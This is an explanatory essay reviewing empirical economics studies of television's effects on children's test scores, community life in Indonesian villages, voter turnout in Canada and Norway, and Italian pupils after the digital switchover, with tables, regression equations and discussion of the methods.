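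The comparison is less favourable to television per hour, because children spent far longer in Abecedarian care than watching television. Gentzkow and Shapiro put the effect of Abecedarian care at roughly 0.01 standard deviations per year for each daily hour. If preschoolers watched 1.5 hours of television a day, a harm of 0.03 per year would be 0.02 per daily hour, or twice as much. The estimate is also consistent with a child who had a television at home from age two to age six losing about 0.15 standard deviations in total, which many parents would care about.

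Test scores might also miss other kinds of harm. Early exposure had no clear effect on time spent on homework or on how far pupils wanted to go in school. Pupils with more exposure read fewer books over the summer, by 0.08 standard deviations per year of exposure, but this result was borderline significant and seems at odds with their higher reading scores. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no evidence in census records that preschool television reduced schooling or adult wages, but the census gave only people's state of birth, which is a poor indicator of when their town got television.

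### What television replaced

The average hides differences between children that may matter more than the average itself.

| Effect of one more year on the average score | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mother finished high school | +0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mother did not finish high school | +0.04 | 0.03 |
| English spoken at home | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| Another language spoken at home | +0.08 | 0.05 |
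| White pupils | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Non-white pupils | +0.05 | 0.05 |

Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that the effect of television depends on what a child would otherwise have been doing. An hour of *I Love Lucy* may teach a child some words, but the child probably loses if it replaces an hour of a parent reading aloud. If it replaces an hour with little conversation or play, the child may gain. Children from poorer or less educated homes would then gain most, because on average television replaced less stimulating activities for them.

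There is some direct evidence of what children gave up to watch television. In 1959 Schramm, Lyle and Parker compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with those in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio, 33 fewer on play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep, which together account for all of the viewing time. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (2006), an earlier version of the study, cites a survey of 622 Boston children in 1950 and 1951 in which those with television also lost more than an hour of active play.

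Each gap in the table is too uncertain on its own to prove the explanation, so Gentzkow and Shapiro combined the family traits into one index. The index uses those traits to predict how often someone read to a pupil before the pupil started school, based on pupils' own reports. The benefit of a year of television was 0.037 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation lower a child was on the index, a statistically significant difference. Children at the 10th percentile of the index gained 0.09 standard deviations per year of exposure. At the 90th percentile, the estimate was a loss of 0.03, which could easily be chance.

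This is better evidence, but the index measures family background more than reading. Children from homes where nobody spoke English may have gained because broadcasts taught them English, regardless of what activities television replaced. Differences in viewing time don't seem to explain the pattern, at least for mothers' education. Children of less educated mothers were less likely to have a set but watched slightly more when they had one, and correcting for both differences changed the estimates little.

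Each year of television exposure lowered white pupils' general knowledge scores by 0.09 standard deviations (standard error 0.04), an exception to the otherwise benign results. This is one of four statistically significant results among 36 estimates for separate groups and subjects. The other three are gains in vocabulary or reading among the less advantaged groups. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 estimates, so none of the four is strong evidence on its own.

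The average also depends on who was in the sample. The survey deliberately included many non-white pupils, who made up more than a third of those in the analysis. If these pupils really did gain more than white pupils, the average for all American children of the time would be lower than 0.02 and closer to zero.

### Older children and later programmes

Gentzkow and Shapiro noted three limits on their result. It covers only exposure in early childhood. Almost every child in the sample lived in a market with television by the age of six, so they compared children who started at two with children who started a few years later, and no group grew up without it. The result also covers only long-run effects, so the estimates would miss a child who fell behind at seven and caught up by twelve, or any immediate effect on violence or weight. Finally, it covers only the television of the 1950s. They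 doubted that later programmes were worse, since *The Simpsons* did not seem obviously less demanding than *Superman*, but they had no data on this.

A Norwegian study bears on the first and third of these limits. The public broadcaster NRK had a monopoly in Norway until December 1981, when the government let private companies distribute commercial satellite channels by cable. Cable networks reached different municipalities at different times. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2017) uses these dates to compare young people who had cable for more or fewer years of childhood. More cable television lowered boys' cognitive ability and their chance of finishing high school, but did not change girls' high school completion.

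Markussen reported the effect sizes in *«Idiotboksen»* ("The Idiot Box"), a 2016 column in the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv. The study covered people born from 1974 to 1987 and measured boys' ability with the armed forces' conscript test. Each year of access to cable lowered boys' scores by 0.08 IQ points and the share who finished high school by 0.3 percentage points. IQ scales usually have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the yearly loss is about 0.005 standard deviations. Over 18 years, the loss is 1.4 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

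The Norwegian estimate does not contradict the American one, which could not rule out yearly harms six times as large. An effect of the Norwegian size would have been too small to detect in the Coleman data. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Norwegian one is an intention-to-treat effect that includes homes without a cable subscription. But even if only a third of the homes with access subscribed, the loss per subscribing home would be about 0.016 standard deviations a year, still within the American range.

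The dates when cable arrived in Norway were less accidental than the dates when television arrived under the American freeze, because cable companies built first where people lived close together. If schools in Norwegian towns were getting worse for some other reason, the decline could be wrongly attributed to cable. But that should have lowered girls' graduation rates too, and they did not fall.

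The change in Norway was also different because children there already had a public channel. Access to cable raised viewing by 10 to 20 minutes a day. All of the increase was light entertainment, some of which replaced educational programmes. Boys with cable read less, but girls did not. This fits the idea that television's effect depends on the activity it displaces, and it is a reason not to apply the American result to every kind of television.

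The Norwegian evidence on age and family background is less settled. An early version of the work, in Hernæs's *Essays in applied microeconomics* (2015), reported particularly large effects for children in elementary school, which Gentzkow and Shapiro's design could not have detected. A later draft also found large effects from preschool exposure, so age alone does not explain the difference between the countries. The early version found the most harm among sons of low-income parents, whereas the published article's estimates are most negative for boys from more educated families. The published pattern matches the American one, but it is weak support because the result changed so much between drafts.

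Displacement can also explain almost any result after the fact, because researchers can say television replaced something worse if scores rise, or something better if they fall. Testing the idea requires measuring what children gave up, as the Norwegian study did with reading. *Television and Academic Achievement* (Nieto Castro, 2025) measured this for Britain's switch from analogue to digital broadcasting, which happened at different dates in different areas. Households went from five channels to as many as forty, according to Lund University's *Can technological innovations in entertainment boost academic performance?*. Children watched more and their test scores rose, mainly among disadvantaged pupils, who spent less time in the kinds of company where children drink alcohol. An early draft, *Digital television* (2017), put the average gain at 0.028 standard deviations, and another draft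 found no change in time spent on homework. By contrast, *More Channels, Lower Scores* (Caria, Checchi and colleagues, 2026) found that Italy's digital switch lowered scores, mostly among primary school children.

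## Television and community life in Indonesian villages

Television may also have taken time that people would have spent in clubs, at meetings or with neighbours. In a lecture published in 1995, the American political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television for much of the decline in social capital, by which he meant the networks, norms and trust that help people pursue shared aims. Surveys showed that Americans' membership of groups had fallen by about a quarter since 1974, and their trust in other people by about a third since 1972. The decline came mostly from younger generations replacing older ones. People born from about 1910 to 1940 joined more groups and trusted others more than people born later, who did not seem to be catching up as they aged. The older group were the last Americans to grow up without television, which spread from about 10 percent of homes in 1950 to 90 percent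 in 1959.

Putnam estimated that the growth in viewing might account for a quarter to a half of the total drop. He based this on comparing heavy viewers with light ones, and acknowledged that such comparisons don't clearly show cause. The generational pattern is not much better evidence, because Americans who grew up after the war differed from their parents in many other ways. Putnam ruled out some of these, including longer working hours and more frequent house moves, but in The American Prospect (2005) he wrote that he had overlooked three: growing inequality, growing diversity and the decay of organisations that mobilise people.

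Putnam relied on one study of three Canadian towns for evidence of cause and effect. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams led the study and described it in *The Impact of Television* (1986). One town, which the researchers nicknamed Notel, got television only in late 1973. According to the book's description on AbeBooks, the team studied all three towns just before then and again two years later. One of the other towns already had a single Canadian channel, and the third had that channel and the three major American networks. McMillen, in *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, a comic about the research, says that mountains blocked the signal to Notel, a town of 658 people, and that its residents had petitioned for television. An unusual fondness for clubs therefore does not explain why they had none. Putnam reports that participation in social, recreational and community activities fell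 among people of all ages after television arrived.

Only one of the three towns changed, so a local event in Notel during those two years, such as a popular hockey coach leaving, could have produced the same result. The American rollout covers far more places, but there are few detailed records of group participation in the 1950s. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) uses much better records from rural Indonesia, where mountains also determine who can watch what.

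### Mountains between villages and transmitters

Between September 2003 and August 2004, Olken surveyed 606 villages in East and Central Java, with an average population of about 4,400. All of them were about to build a road with money from a World Bank loan, and he had designed the survey to study those projects. Indonesia by then had 11 national television channels. The survey asked about nine, and the average household could receive about five. Seven in ten households owned a television, and respondents reported watching about two hours of television and listening to about one hour of radio a day.

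Olken compared villages by how many channels they could receive, which households don't choose, rather than by how much television people watched. Comparing them by viewing could be misleading, since people may watch more when an incompetent village head lets the local groups collapse and there is nothing else to do.

Reception has a problem of its own, because broadcasters place transmitters to reach the big cities, and villages near cities differ from remote ones. Olken dealt with this by comparing villages only within the same district, an area equivalent to a square about 33 kilometres on each side. He also held constant a village's elevation, its distance from the nearest city, and its distance and travel time to the nearest major town. Most of the remaining differences in reception come from mountains, which block the signal to one village and not to another nearby. The main regression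 is

$$\log G_{vsd} = \alpha_d + \beta\,C_{sd} + \delta X_{vsd} + \varepsilon_{vsd}$$

G is the number of social groups in village v, which lies in subdistrict s of district d. C is the average number of channels that households in the subdistrict can receive, α is a baseline shared by all villages in the district, and X represents the village's other traits. Because the equation uses the logarithm of G, 100 × β is roughly the percentage change in the number of groups for each extra channel.

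Olken had to assume that villages in the same district with similar traits would have had the same number of groups without the extra channels, because this design, unlike difference-in-differences, does not subtract each village's earlier number of groups.

He tested this on 24 village traits, most of them measured before private television arrived. Three were related to reception. Worryingly, villages with better reception were less likely to have had a social welfare group in 1990. None of the three relationships was statistically significant after he dropped the two subdistricts, out of 155, with the most extreme reception. Dropping subdistricts after seeing the imbalance is not ideal, but the estimates for community life were similar when he included them all.

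### The effect of an extra channel

To count groups, interviewers asked the head of each hamlet to list every group, activity and regular meeting in the hamlet, prompting him with 12 categories. They also asked a randomly chosen adult in each sampled household which groups he or she had taken part in during the past three months. The table gives the estimated effect of one more channel, which is about the typical difference in reception between subdistricts of the same district.

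| Outcome | Average | Effect of one more channel | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of television and radio a day | 180 | +14.2 | 3.0 |
| Social groups in the village | 179 | −6.8% | 2.6 |
| Meetings attended per adult in three months (hamlet heads' reports) | 11 | −11.1% | 4.5 |
| Kinds of group an adult took part in (own report) | 4.3 | −0.19 (4.4%) | 0.10 |
| Times an adult took part in three months (own report) | 22.8 | −0.97 (4.2%) | 0.76 |
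| Share who say people in general can be trusted | 25% | −3.6 points | 1.0 |

All the estimated effects on community life are negative. The fall in the number of groups is about two and a half times its standard error, while the 4.4 percent fall in the number of kinds of activity just misses the usual threshold for significance. The fall in how often people took part could easily be due to chance.

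These are the effects of adding channels in villages that already had television. Two private networks reached nearly every village, 97 percent of households watched television on an average day, and extra channels did not lead more households to buy a set. The effect of going from no television to one channel might be much larger than 7 percent, or smaller.

Groups connected with village government declined most. These include neighbourhood associations, school committees and *gotong royong*, the tradition of jointly maintaining roads and other shared property. Religious groups, mostly for studying the Koran, declined less, and the change was not statistically significant. Health and women's groups did not seem to change. The number of groups running a rotating savings scheme, in which members pay into a pot at each meeting and take turns to collect it, fell by about 14 percent per channel.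 The average payment at each meeting stayed the same, so villagers saved less this way in total.

Olken also asked about visits to and from friends and neighbours in the past week. These seemed to fall too, although not significantly in every version of the analysis, which is some evidence that people were not simply replacing formal groups with evenings watching television at a friend's house. The fall was largest for visits involving households without a television. Olken suggests that families with a set increasingly preferred to stay at home and watch it, so people without a television may have lost company because their neighbours had one. Averages over all adults would include this spillover within the village.

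Lost time can explain only part of the pattern. An extra 14 minutes a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months, but the average adult attended only about one fewer meeting in that time. Most of the extra viewing and listening must therefore have replaced other activities or, in the case of radio, accompanied them. It is also hard to see why a shortage of time would lower trust. Olken asked people whether they could trust several groups or had to be careful in dealing with them. Each extra channel lowered trust in other villagers by 5.3 points and in the president by 3.3 points. Trust in people from the respondent's own neighbourhood fell by only 1.2 points, which is not significant. Perhaps television changes people's views of those they know less well, but Olken had no data on which programmes respondents watched.

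### Television or radio

The extra 14 minutes consist of about seven minutes of television and seven of radio. The extra radio listening probably comes from better radio reception rather than from the additional television channels, since mountains that block television also tend to block radio. Olken modelled both signals in Central Java and found correlations between them of 0.52 to 0.70, even within districts. He had no data on which radio stations a village could receive, so he could not hold radio reception constant.

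If each daily minute of television changes the number of groups by *a* percent and each minute of radio by *b* percent, the estimate implies only that

$$7a + 7b \approx -6.8$$

If radio has no effect, television reduces the number of groups by almost 1 percent for each minute of daily viewing. If the two have the same effect, each reduces it by about half a percent per minute. The same data fit either case, and surveying more villages with the same two signals would not show which is right. A researcher would need places that receive one medium well and the other badly. The distinction matters because people can listen to the radio while cooking or working, but television usually keeps them sitting in front of it.

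### Village meetings and road projects

Putnam had argued in earlier work on Italy that places with less social capital are worse governed. The road projects let Olken test part of this claim, because villages planned the work at an open meeting and the builders had to account for the money at three more meetings. Olken's staff attended all four, listed who came and recorded what people discussed.

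Each extra channel reduced meeting attendance by about 3 percent. It had no measurable effect on the number of people who spoke, the number of problems raised, the chance that someone raised a corruption problem, or the chance that the meeting took serious action, such as replacing a supplier. The estimate for the number of speakers is imprecise, a rise of 0.2 percent with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so that number could have fallen by as much as attendance.

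Olken measured theft after the roads were finished. Engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate how much material the builders had used, surveyed suppliers for prices and asked villagers what the project had paid in wages. On average, villages claimed to have spent roughly 27 percent more than the resulting cost estimate. Olken estimates that each extra channel narrowed this gap by about three percentage points, with a standard error of about two. This rules out all but a tiny increase in theft. It is not good evidence of a decrease, because the estimate is no longer statistically significant when Olken changes which subdistricts he includes.

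Social capital may still matter for government. Television could affect how a village is run in other ways, although national channels almost never cover a village road. In an experiment on the same meetings, Olken handed out extra invitations in randomly chosen villages, which raised participation but had no significant effect on theft. For road building in particular, a few more or fewer villagers at a meeting may make no difference.

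### Private television after 1993

Olken's second design uses change over time. Until 1993, households outside a few cities could receive only TVRI, the government station. Private stations then spread across the country, but some places could receive many more than others. Within each district, Olken tested whether community life had changed differently in the subdistricts that gained more channels.

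Olken measured community life with two sets of government surveys. A census of villages in 1990 and 2003 recorded whether each village had any sports, arts, public service or youth organisations. A household survey asked 17,849 people in 1991 and 155,832 in 2003 whether they had taken part in various groups in the past three months. In 2006, village heads reported how many channels their villages received, and Olken assumed that every place had received one channel before private television.

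Each extra television channel reduced the chance that a person took part in any group by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 1 point), from an average of 54 percent. The number of kinds of organisation in a village, out of four, fell by 0.014 for each extra channel. Over the same years the national average rose from 2.8 kinds to 3.2, so someone comparing the country only before and after private television would have concluded that community life was improving.

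The places that gained the most channels could still have changed differently from the others for reasons unrelated to television. They were usually closer to transmitters, and so to cities. They may also have reacted differently to the end of the Soeharto regime in 1998, since the government stopped promoting neighbourhood and women's organisations after that. To deal with this, Olken used a model that engineers developed to predict how radio waves travel over uneven ground.

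Over open space a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a village twice as far from the transmitter gets a quarter of the power. A mountain in between weakens it further, although some of the signal bends around the peak, and lower frequencies bend more. The model starts from the positions and heights of the antennas, the frequency and a map of elevations, and predicts the power that reaches each subdistrict. Olken then calculated what the power would have been with no obstacles, and used both figures to predict the number of channels:

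$$C_{sd} = \alpha_d + \gamma_1 S_{sd} + \gamma_2 F_{sd} + \delta X_{sd} + \varepsilon_{sd}$$

S is the predicted signal with the mountains in place, and F is the predicted signal without them. Suppose two subdistricts are equally far from the same transmitter, so F is the same for both, but a ridge weakens the signal to one of them by 30 decibels. In Olken's data γ₁ is 0.037, so the subdistrict behind the ridge would receive about 1.1 fewer channels. Olken used the variation in signal caused by terrain as an instrument for the number of channels received after private television arrived.

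With this instrument, each extra channel reduced the chance of taking part in any group by 8.0 points, more than three times the earlier figure. The effect on kinds of organisation shrank to 0.005 and was not significant. Olken considers the results similar in kind, which is true of participation. But the size of the participation effect is hard to accept. If it is the same for each channel, the roughly five channels gained by the average subdistrict would imply a loss of 40 points from a national average of 55. Correcting for errors in the village heads' reports could explain some of the increase in the estimate. Mountains may also cut villages off from other things that spread between 1991 and 2003, such as better roads, and the estimate would then include their effects.

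The two designs also support each other less than they seem to. The national analysis relies on village heads' reports of reception. When Olken used those reports in Java instead of his own measure, he found no significant effect of extra channels on viewing or on the number of groups. He thinks his own question worked better because it asked whether people could receive a channel clearly enough to watch. That is plausible, but it leaves no evidence that the channels counted in the national analysis made anyone watch more. The terrain model predicted reception in Java too weakly to help. The national data also contain only one survey before private television, so Olken reported no check on whether the places that later gained more channels were already changing differently.

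The Java survey therefore deserves more weight. Its main result is that extra television and radio together modestly reduced group life. The two Indonesian designs give different results on some details. For example, religious groups barely changed in Java, but participation in them fell by 1.7 points per channel in the national data.

### Counting groups and asking about trust

In the Java survey, 99 percent of respondents said they had voted in the last parliamentary election, partly out of habit from the Soeharto years, when voting was effectively compulsory. Turnout could therefore barely vary between villages, so Olken had to measure community life directly.

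The measured effect of television depended heavily on how detailed the data on groups were. The village census records only whether a village has at least one organisation of each kind, so a village that goes from six sports clubs to one looks unchanged. An extra channel reduced the census measure by about half a percent, but reduced the number of groups on the hamlet heads' lists by about 7 percent. Some of the difference probably comes from the poorer data on channels, but a yes-or-no question would miss much of the decline anyway.

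Detailed questions have errors too. Respondents reported taking part in groups about 23 times in three months, while the hamlet heads' figures imply about 11 meetings per adult. People may exaggerate how often they go, or hamlet heads may forget small gatherings. Either error could be the same in villages with good and poor reception, and if so it would not create a false effect of television. This is more plausible for a list of groups than for a question about trust, because television might change how people answer without changing how they treat one another. Surveys of loneliness among AI users have the same problem. Olken cites experiments in which people who said they trusted others were more likely to be trustworthy in games and to repay small loans. Attendance lists from the road meetings avoid the problem because Olken's staff saw who came.

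The Java survey measured groups, trust and attendance in detail but only once, about ten years after private television arrived. The national surveys go back to 1990 and 1991 but included only a few simple questions about groups. Olken therefore could not measure in detail how community life had changed.

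## Public and private television in Canada, state television in Norway

The American study measured exposure to television in years and the Indonesian one in channels, and neither distinguished stations by what they broadcast. In Canada, researchers can also compare two kinds of station. From 1952 to 1958 the government allowed only one station in each market, so viewers got either a public station, whose news was mostly national, or a private one that also covered local affairs. Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, estimated that television lowered turnout in federal elections by two to three percentage points, and that turnout fell only in districts with public television. They argue that a lack of local news explains the fall. Turnout probably did fall in those districts, but Canada had only a dozen public transmitters, the first of them in its two largest cities, so it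 is hard to separate the effect of the news from other differences between districts.

### One station per market

The public broadcaster, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), opened the first two stations in Montreal and Toronto in September 1952. The government was in a hurry because it feared the country would come to depend on American programmes, which cost less to import than Canadian ones did to make. It therefore refused to license a second station in any area while other areas had none. Within two years 75 percent of Canadians lived in range of a signal, and by 1958 about 90 percent did.

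Such a fast rollout leaves few elections to study. Canada held federal elections in 1953, 1957 and 1958. Bühler and Dickens estimated the signal in 263 electoral districts with a terrain model like the one used for Indonesia, giving more weight to more populated places. By the 1953 election, 98 districts had watchable television, 83 more had it by 1957, and 6 more by 1958. After 1953, the comparison group consisted mostly of the 76 districts that still had no adequate signal in 1958, which were probably more remote than the rest.

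The choice of comparison group doesn't seem to matter much, though. In the districts that had television by 1953, turnout fell by 3.1 points relative to the 76 districts without it, and by 2.5 points relative to those that got it between the 1953 and 1957 elections.

### Expected exposure

The fixed effects in the usual difference-in-differences regression remove permanent differences and shared changes, as the county and region-year terms did in Gentzkow's regression. They do not remove changes that affect only districts well placed to get a signal. A district near Toronto, for example, was likely to get one early in almost any order of construction. If such districts were also changing in other ways in the 1950s, perhaps because suburbs were growing, their turnout would have changed differently from that of remote districts even without television. Fixed effects would leave this difference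 in the estimate, even if a lottery had decided which station opened first.

The econometricians Borusyak and Hull published a remedy in 2023. The researcher calculates each place's expected exposure given its location, then uses only the difference between actual and expected exposure.

Suppose a country will build one television station before the next election, and is equally likely to build it at site 1, 2 or 3. Districts A, B and C are each within reach of two sites, while D, E and F are each within reach of one. Without television, turnout would rise by three points in A, B and C and stay level in the others. Television lowers turnout by two points in every district it reaches. The country builds the station at site 1.

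| District | Sites within reach | Expected signal | Actual signal | Actual minus expected | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 | +1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 | +1 |
| C | 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | +3 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | +2/3 | −2 |
| E | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

On average, turnout does not change in the three districts with television (A, B and D) and rises by 1 in the three without it. Difference-in-differences gives −1, half the true effect of −2, because two of the three districts with television are central districts, where turnout was rising anyway. Comparing districts with the same expected signal (A and B with C, and D with E and F) gives −2 both times. Regressing the change in turnout on actual minus expected signal also gives −2.

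Nobody knows the true odds for Canada's transmitters, so Bühler and Dickens had to model them. They did this in four steps:

1. They gave every transmitter that opened between 1952 and 1968 a score based on its opening year, from 1 for the earliest down to 0 for the latest. Toronto scores 1, and Timmins, a remote northern city that got television in 1957, scores 0.69.
2. For each year, they added a random number to every score and switched on the transmitters with the highest totals, as many as really operated that year.
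3. They used the terrain model to calculate the signal each district would have received from this invented network.
4. They repeated this 500 times and averaged the results to get each district's expected signal for the year.

They then added the expected signal to the regression as a control:

$$Y_{dt} = \alpha_d + \alpha_t + \beta\,S_{dt} + \gamma\,\mu_{dt} + \phi_t X_d + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

Y is turnout in district d at election t, and the two α terms are the fixed effects. S is the actual signal, μ is the expected signal, and X holds the district's early characteristics, such as population density and earnings, whose influence can differ at each election. Because the equation includes μ, β depends only on how much stronger or weaker the signal was than expected.

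The table shows the estimated effect of getting a watchable signal, in percentage points of turnout, with standard errors in brackets. The middle row uses Olken's approach, which controls for the signal a district would receive if the land were flat and open.

| Correction for location | No district traits | Population density | All district traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.97 (0.53) | −1.65 (0.58) | −0.92 (0.57) |
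| Signal over open ground | −2.40 (0.53) | −2.03 (0.59) | −1.51 (0.57) |
| Expected signal | −3.01 (0.77) | −2.96 (0.83) | −2.26 (0.80) |

All nine estimates are negative, but the correction changes their size considerably. With all the district traits included, the estimated fall is 0.9 points without the correction, which could be chance, and 2.3 points with it. There is some reason to prefer the corrected figure, because densely populated districts had stronger signals in 1953, and this link disappears after controlling for expected signal but not after controlling for the signal over open ground.

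The correction also has a weakness, because the scores in step 1 come from the dates when stations actually opened, so the invented networks resemble the real one by construction. In the example, this would be like giving site 1 better odds because the station ended up there. Bühler and Dickens tried 23 other ways of drawing the networks, including some that gave every transmitter the same chance. The eight that passed their two tests gave almost the same answer as the main version. However, one test kept only the versions that were correlated with what the uncorrected regression left unexplained, and those are the versions that can move the estimate, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. When they dropped the other test, the smallest estimate was about 40 percent below the main one. Television very likely lowered turnout in Canada, but the effect could be anywhere from about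 one to three percentage points.

### Public and private stations

Public and private stations both carried the CBC's national programmes, and private stations added local news, according to Brock University's *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement* (2026). Local news was cheap to make and popular, which helped private owners pay for American shows. The CBC made most of its programmes in a few big centres for the whole country.

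In programme records from one week in January 1956, private stations broadcast 40 minutes of locally made information in prime time for every hour of national information, and public stations broadcast 18 minutes. The claim that private stations had more than twice as much local information comes from these figures. As a share of all prime-time information, the gap is smaller, at 40 percent against 23 percent. In the daytime, the gap in these shares was much larger, at 96.5 percent against 5.1 percent. The records cover only English-language stations, and they classify programmes by where they were made, not by whether they covered local politics.

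Bühler and Dickens measured signals on a decibel scale, on which 50 is roughly the minimum for a good picture. Their main estimate is that, at a signal of 60, public television lowered turnout by 2.5 points. Private television raised it by about one point, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they entered the two signals separately, public television lowered turnout by 2.6 points and private television by 0.5, each with a standard error of about half a point. A fall of 1.5 points in private districts would still be compatible with that second estimate. Private television clearly did less harm to turnout than public television in these data, but the estimates don't establish that it had no effect.

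The standard errors are probably too small, as in Gentzkow's study, because Bühler and Dickens clustered them by electoral district although one transmitter could serve many districts. By 1958 the network had 43 private transmitters and only 12 public ones, so clustering by transmitter would leave at most 12 clusters for the public estimate. Bühler and Dickens showed that dropping any single district barely changes the estimated overall effect of television. Dropping all the districts served by one station would be a harder test.

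### Local information or something else

Because public and private stations differed in more than their news, Bühler and Dickens checked three other explanations for the gap in turnout. Public stations did not show more entertainment, which might have distracted voters; it filled 71 percent of their airtime and 75 percent of private stations'. Neither kind of television significantly changed the parties' vote shares, which suggests that the gap did not come from a political slant at the CBC that put off some voters. Public television also does not seem to have drawn more readers away from newspapers, since daily circulation per person changed by similar amounts in 11 cities with public stations and 31 with private ones. This last comparison is only a rough check because it averages over years before and after television arrived.

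A harder problem is that the CBC had first choice of location. The government accepted private applications only for areas that the CBC neither served nor had announced plans to serve. The CBC took Montreal and Toronto, while the first private station opened in Sudbury, a much smaller city. Any Toronto station, public or private, has to divide its local news among many electoral districts. In the United States, Gentzkow found that television lowered off-year turnout more in markets with many congressional districts. The 500 redrawn networks don't solve this problem, because they change when stations open but not who owns them. The regression does let turnout follow a different path in denser or more urban districts, but it uses density from 1931 and urbanisation from 1911.

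Events after 1958 allow a partial test of whether a lack of local news had kept people from voting. Public stations began regular local bulletins at the end of the 1950s, and from 1958 a public and a private station could compete in the same market. If the lack of local news had mattered, the turnout gap between public and private districts should have narrowed in the 1960s. The table shows how many points higher turnout was with private than with public television at a signal of 60, using data to 1958 and data to 1968.

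| Correction for location | 1935–1958 | 1935–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 (1.2) | 1.4 (1.0) |
| Signal over open ground | 2.9 (3.5) | 0.5 (1.0) |
| Expected signal | 3.5 (1.4) | 3.3 (1.1) |

The gap narrows in the first two rows, as the local-news explanation predicts, but hardly changes in the version Bühler and Dickens prefer. People who lost the habit of voting in the 1950s may not have regained it when local news arrived. Or turnout in the cities the CBC chose may have followed a different trend for other reasons. The later data are also harder to interpret, because researchers can't tell which station people watched once they had a choice.

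Bühler and Dickens also studied members of Parliament (MPs), who should pay more attention to their districts if local news lets voters monitor them. They searched parliamentary speeches for the names of places in each MP's own district. In the 2024 version, MPs from districts with private television mentioned these places more often, while MPs from districts with public television did not change. In the version published in 2026, the change instead appears in districts with public television. According to 190researchblog's account of *National Content, Local Consequences*, MPs there made their speeches less local by 0.29 standard deviations, and the value of incumbency rose by about 11 percent. The 2024 version found no advantage for incumbents.

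The published pattern fits the turnout result better, since voters and politicians now both change in the public districts. In both versions, MPs with private stations talk more about their districts than MPs with public ones. But the change among MPs appears in the private districts in one version and in the public districts in the other, so the result probably depends a good deal on how the authors measured it, and it supports the local-news explanation less than it first appears to.

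Evidence from the United States makes the explanation more plausible. The political scientist Daniel Moskowitz found that local television news helps Americans learn about their governors and senators and encourages them to split their ticket (Niskanen Center, *Can TV News Keep Politics Local?*, 2021). Local news probably accounts for some of the Canadian gap, but we can't tell from the study how much.

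### State television and cable in Norway

National news on a public channel does not always lower turnout. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (Sørensen, 2016) found that state television in Norway quickly became an important source of political news and modestly raised turnout. The state broadcaster extended its signal across the country in the 1960s and 1970s, and the date when a municipality got it depended mostly on geography. Sørensen compared turnout in municipalities that got television at different times, using four decades of elections. A second analysis followed individual voters through three successive election studies, which removes the effect of permanent differences between people.

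The design's main weakness is that, as in Indonesia, the mountains that delayed television may also have delayed roads and other services.

In Norway, state television raised voter turnout, and commercial television later lowered it. In *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy*, Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018) used the spread of cable after 1981, the same rollout that Hernæs, Markussen and Røed used to study schooling. Turnout in municipal elections fell where more homes had cable, and people there got less political information from the media. National differences in voting can't explain the opposite effects, since both studies are of Norway. However, the studies cover different decades, and cable mostly added entertainment to what the state channel already offered.

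"Television" was therefore several treatments, and a study that pools them gives an average that depends on the mix. If public television lowered turnout by 2.5 points and private television had no effect, a country with equal numbers of viewers for each would show a fall of 1.25 points, which is wrong for both groups. Researchers can also compare two kinds of content when no places without the technology remain. But that comparison leaves out any effect the two kinds share, such as a fall in turnout caused by entertainment that both public and private stations broadcast.

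It is less clear why public television lowered turnout in Canada and raised it in Norway. The voting systems may be part of the reason. Canadians elect one MP for each district, so they need to know something about the local candidates, whereas Norwegians vote for party lists and can learn much of what they need to know about the parties from national news. The effect may also depend on what television replaced. A Canadian who gave up a local newspaper for the CBC's national bulletin lost local information, while a Norwegian who had followed little political news before television lost less.

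## Digital television and school results in Italy, 2008–2012

In Canada and Norway, television's effect on turnout seemed to depend on what the stations broadcast. Italian families had owned sets for decades, so the move to digital television was almost entirely a change in what they could watch. Between 2008 and 2012 the government switched off the analogue signal one area at a time. Households that moved to digital gained more than a hundred channels, about a dozen of which showed only cartoons and other children's entertainment.

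Caria and colleagues estimated that by the second spring after the switch to digital television, test scores had fallen by 0.08 standard deviations in literacy and 0.12 in maths, and that the falls were larger in primary school. For children whose homes gained digital television because of the switch, they estimated falls of 0.20 and 0.30. Scores in primary school probably fell, but the evidence comes from a comparison of a few large areas, and the estimates of 0.20 and 0.30 depend on a doubtful assumption.

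### The switch-off

Until 2007 Italians had seven national channels, and children's programmes filled only a few hours a day, mostly on one private channel. That year a European Union directive required an end to analogue broadcasting, and Italian law set a deadline of December 2012. The government divided the country into 16 areas, each with its own switchover date. Sardinia switched first, in October 2008, and the last areas, in the south, switched in June 2012. Caria, Checchi and Paolini (2025) write in *TV Digital Transition in Italy and the Impact on Pupils' Academic Performance*, an earlier version of the study, that the boundaries followed similarities in infrastructure from the 1950s, so local politicians could not manipulate the dates.

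After the switch, a household needed a digital decoder to watch television. Decoders cost less than 200 euros and the government subsidised them in full. Among households with school-age children, ownership rose from about 40 percent in the year before the switch to about 80 percent in the year after.

According to newspaper listings, channels broadcast 12.3 hours of children's entertainment on an average day in 2007 and 179.4 hours in 2013, and only 11 of the later hours were on the old channels. Both totals add up channels that were on air at the same time, so they are a poor measure of how much children watched. In a panel of 16,000 households, children aged 4 to 14 watched two of the new cartoon channels for about 5 minutes a day before the switch and nearly 30 minutes two years after it. They hardly watched the new educational channel.

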